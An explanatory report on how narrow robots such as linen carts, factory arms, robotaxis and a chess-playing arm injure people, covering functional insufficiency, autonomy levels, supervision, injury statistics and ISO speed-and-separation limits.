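# How narrow robots harm people nearby: designed scope, autonomy levels and human supervision

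## Narrow robots, their designed scope and the levels of autonomy

A robot is a machine that takes readings from sensors, computes a movement and carries it out with motors. Most robots in use today are narrow, meaning that their makers built them for one kind of task, such as welding car bodies, vacuuming floors or driving passengers around a city, and that they cannot reason about situations outside that task. A welding arm, for example, cannot detect the people working beside it unless an engineer has added a sensor to do so.

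The designed scope of a narrow robot is the set of tasks, places, people and conditions for which its makers designed and tested it. Accidents happen inside that scope too, but the harder cases for a safety engineer are at its edge, where conditions change and the robot keeps working as before. Malice is rarely involved. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, reviewed the 92 incidents then listed in a public database of AI failures and found some degree of malicious intent in eight. They also observed that the harm AI can do is limited by the power people put directly under its control. They meant all AI, but in a narrow robot that power is easy to identify because most of it is in the motors.

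### Task, movement and representation

A robot cart that carries clean linen from a hospital laundry to the wards can help separate three things that people tend to confuse when they say what a robot "does". The example and its numbers are invented.

The cart's task is to bring a load of sheets from the laundry to a ward cupboard. Its movements are those its motors can produce. It can drive at one metre per second, reverse, and turn on the spot, and it weighs 300 kilograms when loaded. Its representation is the part of the world that its sensors and software cover, which consists of a floor plan, the cart's position on it, and the reflections picked up by a laser scanner that sweeps a single horizontal plane 20 centimetres above the floor.

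The hospital has a ramp with a slope of one in twelve. To move 300 kilograms up it, the robot's motors must push with about 245 newtons, the weight of a 25-kilogram sack. The motors can push just as hard on flat ground, so the robot could injure a person by pushing them against a door frame, even though its task never requires that movement.

The representation can also leave something out. Suppose a patient has fallen and lies with one arm stretched across the corridor. The arm is below the scanner's plane, so the corridor appears empty in the data and the cart drives on. This cart could break the arm, but a very weak one could drive into it without hurting anyone, however little of the ward its software covered.

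### Three routes out of scope

A narrow robot can leave its designed scope in several ways. No standard prescribes the working division below, and a single accident can easily fall into two of its categories.

A narrow robot can harm people when they encounter it in conditions its design excluded. The designers of the linen cart assumed a service corridor with trained staff, but the hospital sends visitors that way during building work. For automated vehicles, engineers record such assumptions in an operational design domain, which states the specific conditions in which the system is meant to function. Recording the assumptions does not enforce them. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that older safety practice left enforcement to a human operator, such as a pilot who is supposed to avoid extreme weather. Without an operator, the machine itself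 must refuse to start outside its domain and respond acceptably when it is forced out of the domain at short notice. One of their examples is a driver-assistance system that repeatedly ran into emergency vehicles, with at least 14 crashes, 15 injuries and one death. The eventual recall addressed no single reproducible defect, but the crashes all involved weak enforcement of the design domain and of the driver's attention.

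A robot can also cause harm when its software has no category for what its sensors detect. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi following a long bus with a pivot in the middle. The taxi's sensors detected both halves of the bus, but its software tracked only the front half, and the taxi drove into the back half. In effect, the software had no category for a single vehicle whose two ends point in different directions.

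The remaining route is the least obvious, because the robot does something its makers expressly allowed, but in the wrong situation. Often the action is a fallback, meaning what a robot is programmed to do after a fault or a collision, such as stopping or pulling over. A fallback is meant to reach a safe state, in which people can leave the machine without danger to anyone. For many machines, that means standing still. But robotaxis that stood still in San Francisco, to avoid a crash in situations they could not handle, got in the way of fire crews and ambulances. Koopman and Widen cite at least 55 reports of interference with emergency responders in the city, and reports from the fire department alone later reached 74. Nobody showed definitively that any of these incidents harmed a person, though harm from a delayed ambulance is hard to trace. The linen cart has the same problem on a small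 scale if it halts across the lift doors while a resuscitation team is waiting to get out.

### Functional insufficiency

Nothing has to break in any of these cases, so they fit poorly with traditional safety engineering, which starts from breakage. ISO 26262, the main international standard on the functional safety of road vehicles, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour. It defines malfunctioning behaviour as a failure, or unintended behaviour, measured against the design intent. Koopman and Widen point out that this assumes a system will be safe if it perfectly implements its design intent.

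A second standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards that can arise even when every part works as specified. Its central term is functional insufficiency, a shortcoming in what a system was specified to do or is technically able to do that can lead to such a hazard. One kind, an insufficiency of specification, is a gap in the requirements, such as failing to specify that people sometimes lie on hospital floors. The other, a performance insufficiency, is a technical limit, such as when a robot is required to detect people on the floor but its scanner gets too faint an echo from dark clothing. Performance insufficiencies also include an inability to prevent, or to detect and mitigate, reasonably foreseeable indirect misuse.

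Either kind can lie dormant for years. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), a paper on error analysis for automated driving, describes how a particular combination of circumstances, which the standard calls a triggering condition, causes one element of the system to produce a dangerously wrong output. That output then contributes to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle. For the cart, the triggering condition is an arm at a height of ten centimetres. The element is the scanner with its software, the wrong output is "corridor clear", and the hazardous behaviour is driving on.

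When a part breaks, such as a corroded switch in the cart's bumper that stops sending a signal, a self-test can find the fault, a technician can replace the part, and a second switch can cover for it in the meantime. These measures don't help the fallen patient. The scanner passes every self-test, and a replacement of the same model, or a second scanner mounted at the same height, will also miss the arm. Protecting the patient requires a changed specification, a different sensor, or a limit on what the cart can do when it is wrong.

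*The Safety Shell* (2023), a paper proposing a safety architecture for automated vehicles, cites an analysis of disengagements, the moments in supervised test drives when the automated system gives up control or the test driver takes it. The analysis attributed 14% of disengagements to a fault and 69% to a functional insufficiency. This suggests that engineers who look only for broken parts would miss most of what goes wrong with automated vehicles. Disengagements are not injuries, however, and the proportions may not apply to other robots, such as a linen cart, which meets far less variety than a test car on public roads.

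*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) explains that the standard's drafters separated functional insufficiencies from faults because the two need different countermeasures, but this gives manufacturers the extra work of keeping two sets of safety documents consistent. The same paper finds the standard vague on how to turn an acceptable level of risk for the whole vehicle into a testable requirement for a single component. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (2024), a study of a trajectory planner, explains that the method sorts hazardous scenarios into known and unknown ones and tries to shrink both groups. A more fundamental problem is that nobody can count the unknown scenarios. Koopman and Widen note that the standard nonetheless presumes that developers can write complete enough specifications before deployment. That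 may be a fair presumption for a cart in one corridor, but it looks optimistic for a vehicle in a city.

Both standards concern road vehicles, but the idea of a functional insufficiency applies equally to robot arms, carts and toys. The rest of this report uses the term in that wider sense.

### Levels of autonomy

Engineers also grade robots by how much of the work a person still does. Each grade, called a level of autonomy, specifies which parts of sensing, deciding and acting the robot does and which a person does.

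The best-known scale of autonomy has ten steps and comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978). *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* reviewed remotely controlled vehicles for searching the seabed and for recovering and handling objects there, and examined how an operator's control changes with the degree of automation. In the wording that later authors use, the person does everything at step 1. At step 4 the computer suggests one course of action, which the person may accept or reject, and at step 5 it carries out the suggestion if the person approves. At step 6 the person has a limited time to veto the action before the computer carries it out. At steps 7 to 9 the computer acts first, and the steps differ in how much it reports afterwards. At step 10 it decides and acts without involving anyone.

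A single autonomy level is too coarse for a machine that does some things alone and others only on command. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, therefore give a separate level to each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying out the action. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a review of farm robots, uses the model this way, applying the ten steps to the decision and action functions. For the linen cart, choosing a path around a parked bed is at step 10, because no person is involved, while choosing which ward gets the sheets is at step 1, so an average would not describe either task.

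Beer, Fisk and Rogers (2014), in *Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction*, applied the idea to robots. Their levels run from teleoperation, where a person controls every movement from a distance, to full autonomy. They divide the work into sensing, planning and acting, the usual building blocks of robot software. Sensing corresponds to acquiring information, planning to analysis and decision, and acting to carrying out the action.

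The usual scale for cars comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. It runs from level 0, where a human does all the driving, to level 5, where the car can drive itself anywhere. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver must keep watching. At level 3, the car drives itself under set conditions, but the driver must take over on request. At level 4, the car drives itself under set conditions without needing anyone to take over.

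Researchers often use the word "autonomy" without defining it. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 500 papers and found that 238 used it only as a label, as in "autonomous robot". Another 235 stated or implied a definition, and in 178 papers the definition amounted to the absence of a human operator while the robot runs. Kim and colleagues propose six forms of autonomy. They also drop the assumption that more work for the robot means less for the person, because in a drone swarm the robots and the person may both be doing a great deal. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a review of hospital robots, also criticizes single labels. It recommends reporting separately what the robot can sense, plan and execute, what the AI can recommend, how far the workflow proceeds without input, and who approves high-risk actions, overrides the system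 and is accountable for the result.

Even the fuller schemes describe how work is divided between human and robot. Their levels don't account for the robot's mass, its speed, the force it can exert or who is nearby. Kim and colleagues give the robot vacuum cleaner as an example of a machine that needs no operator, which puts it at the same level as a linen cart that makes its rounds alone. But the two would hit a person with very different amounts of energy. The energy of a moving body is half its mass times the square of its speed, so a four-kilogram vacuum cleaner at 0.3 metres per second carries 0.18 joules, while the loaded cart at one metre per second carries 150, more than 800 times as much. If the hospital doubles the cart's speed, its energy rises fourfold to 600 joules, and its braking distance also rises fourfold. The cart's level of autonomy stays the same, even if the people in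 the corridor are toddlers rather than porters.

A robot's weight and speed are better guides than its autonomy level to how careful people should be around it. The level matters because it determines whether anyone is in a position to notice that something is wrong.

### Who supervises the cart

With a human in the loop, the robot must wait for a person to approve or command an action before taking it. The linen cart would stop at every junction until a porter pressed a button on a tablet, which puts it at step 5 or below. The porter can save the fallen patient only if he can see the patient. If the tablet shows only the cart's own map, which lacks the patient's arm, he won't see the arm either and will approve the move in good faith. A press at each junction gives him a real check on the cart's movement, but if one press covers a whole delivery, the software decides every turn and swerve.

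With a human on the loop, the robot acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Here a dispatcher in the basement has six carts on a screen and a stop button for each. This is step 6 if the screen announces each move in time for the dispatcher to veto it, and step 7 if it reports the move afterwards. A cart moving at one metre per second covers two metres in the two seconds the dispatcher takes to notice and react, even if the dispatcher is already looking at the right cart. Experimenters have studied for decades how well people keep up this kind of watching.

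The cart may also have no supervisor. A laundry worker loads it, selects a ward and walks away. This is an ordinary way to use a delivery robot. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*, an interview study on workplace robots, describes such machines as taking orders at regular intervals and working without human oversight in between. If the patient falls during one of those intervals, only the cart can prevent the collision.

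The risk then depends on whether anything apart from the task software limits the cart. A cart has loosely constrained autonomy if it can act without approval and no independent mechanism restricts where, how fast or how hard it moves. A cart with a dispatcher can also be loosely constrained, if the dispatcher's button is the only check. The same cart is much less dangerous with a governor that holds it to a slow walk and a bumper wired directly to the motor supply. The bumper provides a protective stop, an automatic halt when a person comes too close or the machine exceeds a limit. It only has to touch the arm of a patient on the floor, at a speed too low to cause injury, and doesn't have to recognise the patient. European machinery law, discussed later, has its own wording for limits on a robot's task and movement space.

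A runtime monitor can provide a similar check in software. It is a simple, separately verified program that overrides the main controller when a limit is about to be broken. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a report by about thirty researchers on a 2024 workshop, describes a partial example from a simulated warehouse, where a program checked the distance between a robot on an overhead gantry and a human operator against constraints derived from standards for robots that work alongside people. Such a check is much easier to verify than the software that plans the robot's work, because it depends on one distance and one limit. It still needs a sensor that detects the person, and a monitor that relied on the linen cart's scanner would also miss the fallen patient.

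The workshop's participants regard the assurance of autonomous systems as an unresolved problem. One practical reason appears in another of their cases, a robotic arm for catching space debris. Monitors caught the faults the researchers deliberately injected, but the trials also showed that some requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation conflicted with the limits of the physical hardware. A hospital that wants to know whether its cart will stop for an arm on the floor will therefore have to test the cart itself with a dummy arm.

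## Factory robots that did not know a person was there

The first robot known to have killed someone was a storage machine at a Ford casting plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. It was five storeys high, and its one-ton carts ran on rubber wheels and used mechanical arms to move castings on and off shelves. According to *Family of robot victim wins suit* (1983), an Associated Press trial report in the Michigan Daily, the machine had appeared to be giving workers wrong counts of the parts on its shelves, and the family's lawyers said it had also been running too slowly. On 25 January 1979, Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker, climbed into the racks after being asked to get parts by hand. The arm of one of the carts hit him in the head and killed him.

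The robot kept working, and nobody found him for half an hour, according to *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023). Layne worked at the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US government's research institute for workplace safety.

### What went wrong at Flat Rock

The movement that killed Williams was apparently not a fault in the ordinary sense, unlike the wrong parts counts. The cart's task was to travel to a shelf and move castings in or out, and the accounts of the case describe no error in how it did so. It had no means of detecting a person in the racks, because the designers assumed that nobody would be there while the carts were running. This is an insufficiency of specification, like the linen cart's missing requirement about people on the floor. Correcting the inventory would not have made the carts any less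 dangerous to the next person who climbed in.

The fault still mattered because it gave Williams a reason to be in the racks. Factory robots mostly work without people beside them, and people tend to approach them when something has stopped working.

A lower level of autonomy would probably not have saved Williams. Like the porter with the tablet, an operator who approved every trip could have protected him only by knowing he was in the racks. A speed limit might not have been enough either. At the linen cart's speed of one metre per second, a one-ton cart has about 450 joules of kinetic energy, three times as much as the linen cart, and Williams was in a confined space.

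His family sued the manufacturer, a division of Litton Industries. According to the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, the family claimed that the robot had no safety mechanisms, not even a noise to warn workers that it was near. In August 1983 a jury deliberated for two and a half hours and awarded the family $10 million. A Litton spokesman told reporters that the company's equipment was not at fault.

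Litton settled for a smaller sum and then tried to recover the money from Ford. It argued that Ford had promised to train its employees well and to let nobody into the storage area unless the lock-out system was on. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected the claim in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc.* (1989) because Ford had never expressly agreed to pay if it broke such a promise, and workers' compensation law shields employers from this kind of liability. The court therefore did not need to decide whether Ford had broken the promise. It called the machine "malfunctioning", which seems right for the parts counts, but it was deciding who should pay and did not analyse how the cart had moved.

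If Litton's account is right, the machine had a lock-out system, but a person could physically climb in without using it. The carts therefore had loosely constrained autonomy whenever someone forgot the lock-out procedure or had never learned it.

### Fences, interlocks and lockout

The traditional protection against an industrial robot is a fence around the whole area the robot can reach, which engineers call a cell. The fence works even if the robot cannot detect people, but it needs a gate because someone must occasionally go in to clear a jam or change a tool.

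An interlock is a switch on that gate that cuts the power to the motors or triggers a protective stop when the gate opens. In a well-designed cell, the robot then stays stopped until someone closes the gate and presses a reset button outside the fence. But the interlock cannot detect whether anyone is still inside. If a colleague shuts the gate behind a mechanic who is kneeling out of sight and presses reset, the robot starts with the mechanic in the cell.

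Lockout is a procedure for preventing a robot from restarting while someone is within its reach. Before going in, the worker turns off the main power switch, locks it in the off position with a personal padlock and keeps the key. The worker then releases any stored energy, such as compressed air or a raised load, and presses the start button to check that nothing moves. Each person who goes in adds their own padlock. A tag on each lock names its owner, hence the American term "lockout/tagout". The procedure leaves the decision to restart with the people the robot could hit, rather than with someone at a control desk who may not know they are there.

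At Flat Rock, an interlocked gate would have stopped the carts when Williams entered the storage area, regardless of his training, and lockout would have kept them stopped.

NIOSH and its state partners investigated deaths that occurred when these steps were not taken. In 1984 a worker in Michigan entered the cell of a die-casting robot without shutting off the power. A report by CDC, the US public health agency that includes NIOSH, says that colleagues found him pinned between the back end of the robot and a steel safety pole meant to restrict unwanted movements of the robot's arm. The robot had stalled against him and kept pressing on his chest. His heart stopped, and he died five days later.

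Two supposedly safe features contributed to that death. The pole limited the robot's movement, but the robot could crush a person against it. The robot was standing still, which is normally safe, but its motors were still pushing. A limit on movement has to leave room for a person, and a stop has to remove the force as well as the motion.

Layne summarises three later investigations, and in each case the robot still had power. One worker was on top of a robot, looking for maintenance tools, when the injection moulding machine it served automatically started its next cycle. A robot waiting for its next part looks much like one that is switched off. In the second case, someone accidentally tripped a light sensor, and a robotic platform moved and struck a worker. In the third, the victim was removing debris from a laser-guided forklift when it reactivated and crushed them.

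### Deaths and injuries on record

It is hard to tell how common such accidents are, because the codes that US statisticians used for the source of an injury had no separate entry for robots. Layne therefore turned to the Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles from death certificates, medical examiners' reports, news stories and other documents. He searched its short written descriptions for words such as "robot", "cobot", "driverless" and "laser guided", then read each match to confirm that a robot was involved.

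The search found 41 deaths between 1992 and 2017. The robot was stationary in 34 of them (83%) and mobile in the other seven. In 32 cases (78%), the robot made contact with the person while moving under its own power. At least 24 of the deaths happened during maintenance. The specific job is known for 17 of those, and 12 of the 17 people were clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting. These jobs are often short, and a worker who expects to be inside for a minute may well skip the padlock to avoid the walk.

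Forty-one deaths in 26 years is about 1.6 a year. Private employers in the same country reported more than 5,000 fatal injuries in 2019. The true number of robot deaths is probably higher, since Layne thinks his keywords missed some cases. He names "manipulator" and "autonomous mobile robot" as terms he could have added. The share of deaths that happened during maintenance is also a minimum, since a description may not mention it. The share of descriptions mentioning maintenance rose from 42% in the first half of the period to 73% in the second. The descriptions also became longer, so better record-keeping could explain much of that rise.

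In *Robot-related injuries in the workplace*, Sanders, Şener and Chen (2024) identified 77 robot accidents from 2015 to 2022 in the Severe Injury Reports of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. Most of the injured people survived. Stationary robots accounted for 54 accidents with 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots accounted for 23 accidents with 27 injuries, mainly fractures of the legs and feet.

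That pattern affects which protection is suitable. A stationary arm mostly harms people who reach or lean into its working area, and a sensor that looks for a whole standing body may miss a hand, so Sanders and colleagues call for guards and collision-avoidance systems that detect individual extremities. A mobile robot hits people low on the body, and a fence doesn't help because the robot has to drive where people walk.

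The largest set of cases comes from *Robot‐Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026), another study from NIOSH with the state's insurance bureau. A keyword search found 2,399 candidate claims. Three reviewers graded each on a five-point scale from definitely robot-related to definitely not, settled the uncertain ones by discussion, and kept 1,076 claims.

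Most of these injuries were minor. In 85% of the claims, the insurer paid only for medical care and the worker missed at most seven days. The remaining 15% accounted for 91% of the $8.3 million in costs, with about half of the total going to six people with permanent total disabilities. Fixed robots were involved in 87% of claims and mobile ones in 6%.

The robot-related claims included several kinds of injury. Contact with objects and equipment caused 58% of them, overexertion 21%, and falls 11%. The overexertion claims included cases such as someone straining their back while loading parts into a robot's workstation. In one of the contact cases, an employee working on an automated guided vehicle reached underneath it for a safety switch, and a wheel moved and ran over his hand.

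Agency workers placed in factories made 98 of the claims, about one in eleven. Suresh and colleagues point out that temporary workers often lack training and don't know the workplace. This makes lockout less reliable, because it works only if the person at the gate knows the procedure, whereas an interlock protects even a newcomer on the first day.

### Missing hours and short descriptions

None of these studies can show how dangerous it is to work near a robot. The usual American injury rate is the number of injuries divided by the hours that all employees worked, multiplied by 200,000, roughly the number of hours that 100 full-time employees work in a year. Calculating such a rate for robots would require the number of hours that people spent near them, which nobody has collected.

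In a hypothetical factory, employees work 400,000 hours in a year and suffer four injuries, a rate of 2 per 100 workers. One of the injuries happens inside a robot cell, where people spend only 10,000 of those hours. The rate inside the cell is then 20, against about 1.5 everywhere else. An hour in the cell is about thirteen times as dangerous as an hour elsewhere, but an analyst who saw only the injuries would report just that robots cause a quarter of them. Layne's maintenance figure is worrying for the same reason. If maintenance takes up a small share of the time that people spend near robots, as seems likely, then 24 of 41 deaths is a disproportionate share, though no one can calculate the risk.

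The same gap makes trends hard to interpret. Yearly claims in Ohio fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020. New safety standards may have helped, as Suresh and colleagues suggest, but fewer factory jobs or a decline in compensation claims of every kind would produce a similar curve, and the series ends in 2020, when the pandemic closed car plants for weeks. The researchers say they could not calculate rates because they lacked reliable employee counts for all employers. Layne counted 19 deaths in the first 13 years and 22 in the next 13, while annual installations of industrial robots worldwide grew from about 50,000 to 400,000. Deaths per robot have therefore very likely fallen.

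The Ohio study classes 75.7% of the claims as collaborative, and its abstract describes them as work with robotic arms "in a shared workspace". The data do not show that collaborative robots, the newer kind that companies sell for work beside people without a fence, cause three-quarters of robot injuries. The reviewers assigned the label from descriptions of one to three sentences, and they applied it to tasks such as assembly, material handling and welding, which conventional robots also do. Many of the claims also date from years before collaborative robots were common.

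The study's reviewers coded 336 robots as uncaged and 150 as caged, and could not tell from the descriptions for the other 590. Since 815 claims are labeled collaborative, at least 479 of those must involve a robot that was caged or whose surroundings were unclear. The 815 figure probably measures how many injured people worked with a robot as part of their job. These claims can't show whether the speed and force limits for robots in shared workspaces, which the next section explains, are adequate.

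### Evidence that robots reduce injuries

Injury records also leave out the accidents that robots prevent. A welding robot can break a mechanic's ribs, but the welders it replaces no longer face years of burns and awkward lifting. Economists compare injury rates between places with more and fewer robots to find the net effect.

Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022), in *Industrial Robots, Workers’ Safety, and Health*, did this for the United States from 2005 to 2011, using OSHA injury data from about 80,000 workplaces a year. They did not know which workplaces had robots, so they estimated each local labour market's exposure to robots. They multiplied each industry's share of local employment in 1990 by the national number of robots per 1,000 workers in that industry, then added up the results. An area with many car workers scores high because car makers use many robots.

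This comparison could mislead if something else, such as a local economic boom, affected both robot adoption and injuries. The researchers therefore used robot adoption in nine European countries to predict adoption in the same American industries, assuming that European purchases reflect progress in robotics and not conditions in Ohio or Michigan.

A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, or 1.34 more robots per 1,000 workers, lowered injuries by about 1.2 per 100 full-time workers a year, 16% of the average. In manufacturing, the reduction was 1.75, or 28%. The rates are based on hours worked, so they do not fall merely because robots replaced some workers. Areas that later gained more robots had no unusual trend in injuries between 1996 and 2001, which supports the conclusion that robots caused the reduction.

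The result is weaker for serious injuries. Injuries that kept people away from work rose by an estimated 0.13 per 100 workers, with a standard error of the same size, so the change is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of roughly 0.13 to a rise of 0.39. The average was 2.15, so a reduction of more than about 6% is unlikely. Gihleb and colleagues note that this measure may be affected by reporting problems. Their sample also consists of larger workplaces in hazardous industries.

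Their definition of a robot comes from the International Federation of Robotics. It counts only machines that users can reprogram for several tasks and explicitly excludes automated storage systems, so it does not cover the machine that killed Robert Williams.

*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) compared robotic and conventional Amazon warehouses and found that robotics was associated with a 40% decrease in severe injuries, defined as those that made the employee miss work, and a 77% increase in non-severe ones. Robots took over much of the heavy lifting and long walks. The remaining workers did fewer kinds of task at a faster pace, and the additional non-severe injuries were especially common in busy periods such as Prime Day.

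George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn't made workers safer* (2025) also draws on thousands of online posts by Amazon workers. Those in robotic warehouses called the job less exhausting, but some reported targets two to three times as high as in conventional warehouses. Some burned out from the repetition, and others "zoned out".

Amazon gives a more favourable account, saying that in 2022 its robotic sites had lower rates of both recordable injuries and injuries that cost working time. The lower rate of lost-time injuries fits the study, but the lower rate of recordable injuries is harder to reconcile with it. If severe injuries fall by 40% and minor ones rise by 77%, the total rises whenever a conventional warehouse has more than about 52 minor injuries for every 100 severe ones. With equal numbers of each, it rises by 18.5%. Both accounts could still be true, because Amazon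 compared sites in a different year and may not have adjusted for other differences between them.

Robots reduced minor injuries in the factory data and severe ones in the warehouses, but the two kinds of robot do different work. Most factory robots take over an entire physical task, such as welding or lifting, so workers no longer bear its strain. The warehouse robots bring goods to a person who still has to reach, grasp and turn, and they bring them faster than the person could have walked to fetch them.

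A fence or a protective stop doesn't prevent a picker from straining her shoulder, because the strain doesn't come from contact with the robot. A lower pick rate or a change of task during the shift would help her. OnLabor's *Amazon's Approach to Robotics Is Seriously Injuring Warehouse Workers* argues that companies should involve workers in planning robotic workplaces from the start, and cites the labour researcher Thomas Kochan, who wants employers to design the technology and the jobs together. An employer that tracks only lost workdays might not notice the problem, because robotic warehouses look safer by that measure.

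## The chess robot that broke a child's finger, and limits on speed and force

Fences and interlocks protect people who don't need to be near a moving robot, but they can't protect someone who has to reach for the same objects as the robot, as a chess player does.

A chess-playing robot broke a seven-year-old boy's finger during a game at the Moscow Chess Open on 19 July 2022, according to Global News (2022). The Moscow Times' *Russian Chess-Playing Robot Breaks Child Prodigy's Finger* (2022) describes him as one of the city's 30 strongest players under nine. He finished the tournament with the finger in a cast.

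The robot was a tabletop arm with six joints and a two-finger gripper, and it was playing three opponents at once, according to the trade magazine Assembly. Konstantin Kosteniuk, the father of the grandmaster Alexandra Kosteniuk, designed it and had exhibited it for more than a decade. The Moscow organisers had rented it.

### The order of moves

A person capturing a chess piece usually removes it and puts their own piece down in a single hand movement. A robot arm with one gripper has to carry the captured piece off the board, then go back for its own piece and set it on the empty square. While the square is empty, an impatient opponent can easily think the move is finished.

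That seems to be what happened in Moscow. McGourty reports in *Chess robot breaks boy's finger* that the robot removed a piece from the square d1 and the boy recaptured there, forgetting that the robot still had to put its own piece on d1. The Washington Times (2022) reports instead that the arm came back to pick up the piece the boy had just set down. In both versions, the arm went to a square where its program still had a step to complete, and the gripper closed on the boy's finger.

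The gripper then stayed closed. The Washington Times reports that it took about 15 seconds to free the boy, with two people visibly pulling at the grip. The footage shows no severe twisting after the arm took hold, according to FOX 9's *Russian chess robot breaks child's finger during Moscow match* (2022), so the squeeze itself probably broke the bone.

None of these reports describes the robot's sensors, so what went wrong can only be guessed from its behaviour. Either nothing detected a hand over the board, or detecting one did not stop the arm. The gripper evidently could not distinguish a finger from a chess piece, and it did not open when the boy and the adults pulled. In the terms used earlier, the robot's representation covered squares and pieces but not hands. This looks like a functional insufficiency, though a fault is also possible. The president of the Moscow Chess Federation,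 Sergey Lazarev, said the operators had apparently overlooked some flaws.

### A rule for the player

Lazarev also blamed the boy's haste, saying that a player has to give the robot time after making a move (Angelova and McCluskey, 2022, *Chess-playing robot breaks boy's finger at Moscow tournament*). Sergey Smagin, vice-president of the Russian Chess Federation, said the child had apparently violated "certain safety rules".

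They are right that the boy would have been unhurt if he had waited a few seconds. But he had no way to stop the arm from moving, whereas a factory worker who follows the lockout rule uses a padlock to keep the robot still.

The organisers' best evidence is the robot's record. McGourty thinks this was its first accident in over a decade, so most players must have waited as required. But he says Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, once nearly had an accident with the same robot. If an adult that experienced can nearly break the rule, a seven-year-old will break it sooner or later, especially since an immediate recapture is one of the most predictable moves in chess.

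Safety engineers rank protective measures in a fixed order, with instructions near the bottom. *Robots and robotic devices* (ISO/TS 15066, 2016), a technical specification from ISO, the international standards organisation, covers industrial robots that share a workspace with people. Under it, designers first try to remove a hazard through the design itself. They then add measures that keep people out or make the machine safe before people can reach it, such as stopping it or limiting its speed and force. Training, signs and information for the user only supplement these measures. Designers must also consider mistakes, foreseeable misuse, reflexes and lapses of concentration.

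The instruction "Wait for the robot" is information for the user. Robophilosophy's *Chess Robot Breaks Finger of Young Opponent at the Moscow Open* objects that a chess player, tense and absorbed in the game, shouldn't also have to adjust to the machine. That seems right, especially for a child.

The organisers could have enforced the rule with a limit on the robot. Some factory presses run only while the operator holds down two buttons, one with each hand. With two such buttons at the player's edge of the table, the arm could move over the board only while the boy held both down, and would stop if he let go of either. The buttons would have to be far enough from the board for the arm to stop before his hand could reach it.

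More human supervision would have helped less than limits on speed and force. The robot chose and made its moves without approval, and the adults nearby could only react. If an operator had approved each move, one approval would probably have covered both of the arm's trips during the capture, and the boy reached out between them. A stop button might have halted the arm with the gripper still closed on his finger, and a gripper can keep injuring someone after it stops moving, as the die-casting robot did when it stalled against a worker's chest.

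### Keeping a protective distance

ISO/TS 15066 allows four methods of sharing a workspace. In one, the robot stands still while someone is in the shared space. In another, it moves only as a person guides it by hand. The other two let the robot carry on with its task with people nearby. Under speed and separation monitoring, it must stop before anyone can touch it. Under power and force limiting, it may touch people, but only gently enough to stay within set limits.

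In 2025 ISO added these methods to ISO 10218, its main safety standard for industrial robots. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compared the documents and found that the distance calculation is now binding. The force limits are unchanged and remain in an annex labelled informative, but the binding text refers to them and requires engineers to measure the forces and pressures of contact.

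For speed and separation monitoring, the central quantity is the protective separation distance, the shortest distance permitted between a person and any dangerous moving part of the robot. If the person comes closer, the robot makes a protective stop. The distance has to cover everything that happens between the moment the person crosses the line and the moment the robot stands still:

S = vₕ(tᵣ + tₛ) + vᵣtᵣ + ½vᵣtₛ + margins

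Here vₕ is the person's speed, vᵣ the robot's speed, tᵣ the time the robot takes to react and tₛ the time it takes to brake. The factor of one half is there because a robot that brakes at a constant rate averages half its original speed while stopping. The margins allow for how far a hand can get into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it, and for errors in measuring the positions of the person and the robot.

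Suppose a person walks towards a robot arm at 1.6 metres per second, the standard walking speed for such calculations, while the arm moves towards the person at 1.0 metre per second. The arm takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to brake, and the margins total 0.3 metres.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel while the robot reacts and brakes | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
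| Robot's travel before it brakes | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Robot's travel while it brakes | ½ × 1.0 × 0.3 | 0.15 |
| Sensing margins | assumed | 0.30 |
| Protective distance | | 1.19 |

More than half of the 1.2 metres is the distance the person walks before the robot stops, which the designer can reduce only by making the robot stop sooner. If the arm moves at 2.0 metres per second with the same brakes, it takes 0.6 seconds to stop, its braking distance rises fourfold to 0.6 metres, and the protective distance grows to about 2.2 metres.

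Svarny, Tesar and colleagues (2019), in *Safe physical HRI*, did this calculation for a real arm that moved at up to 1 metre per second and took 0.43 seconds to brake. They got a distance of 1.17 metres, before allowing for the size of the body parts they were tracking. They note that they used the arm's average speed during braking, as the table does, and that the specification's method is more conservative. With the full speed instead, the example above comes to 1.34 metres.

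Most factories monitor the distance between people and robots with a light curtain, a row of light beams that stops the robot when someone breaks it, or with a scanner that stops the robot when someone enters an inner zone and slows it when someone enters an outer one. These devices are reliable but detect only that something of a certain size has entered a zone. Svarny and colleagues instead used a depth camera and software that located the operator's nose, wrists and other points of the upper body. When any of these points came too close, the arm slowed to 0.42 metres per second, and it stopped only for the head. The work went faster this way than with any other shared-workspace arrangement they tried. But neither the camera nor the software had a safety rating, and the arm could block the camera's view of the operator.

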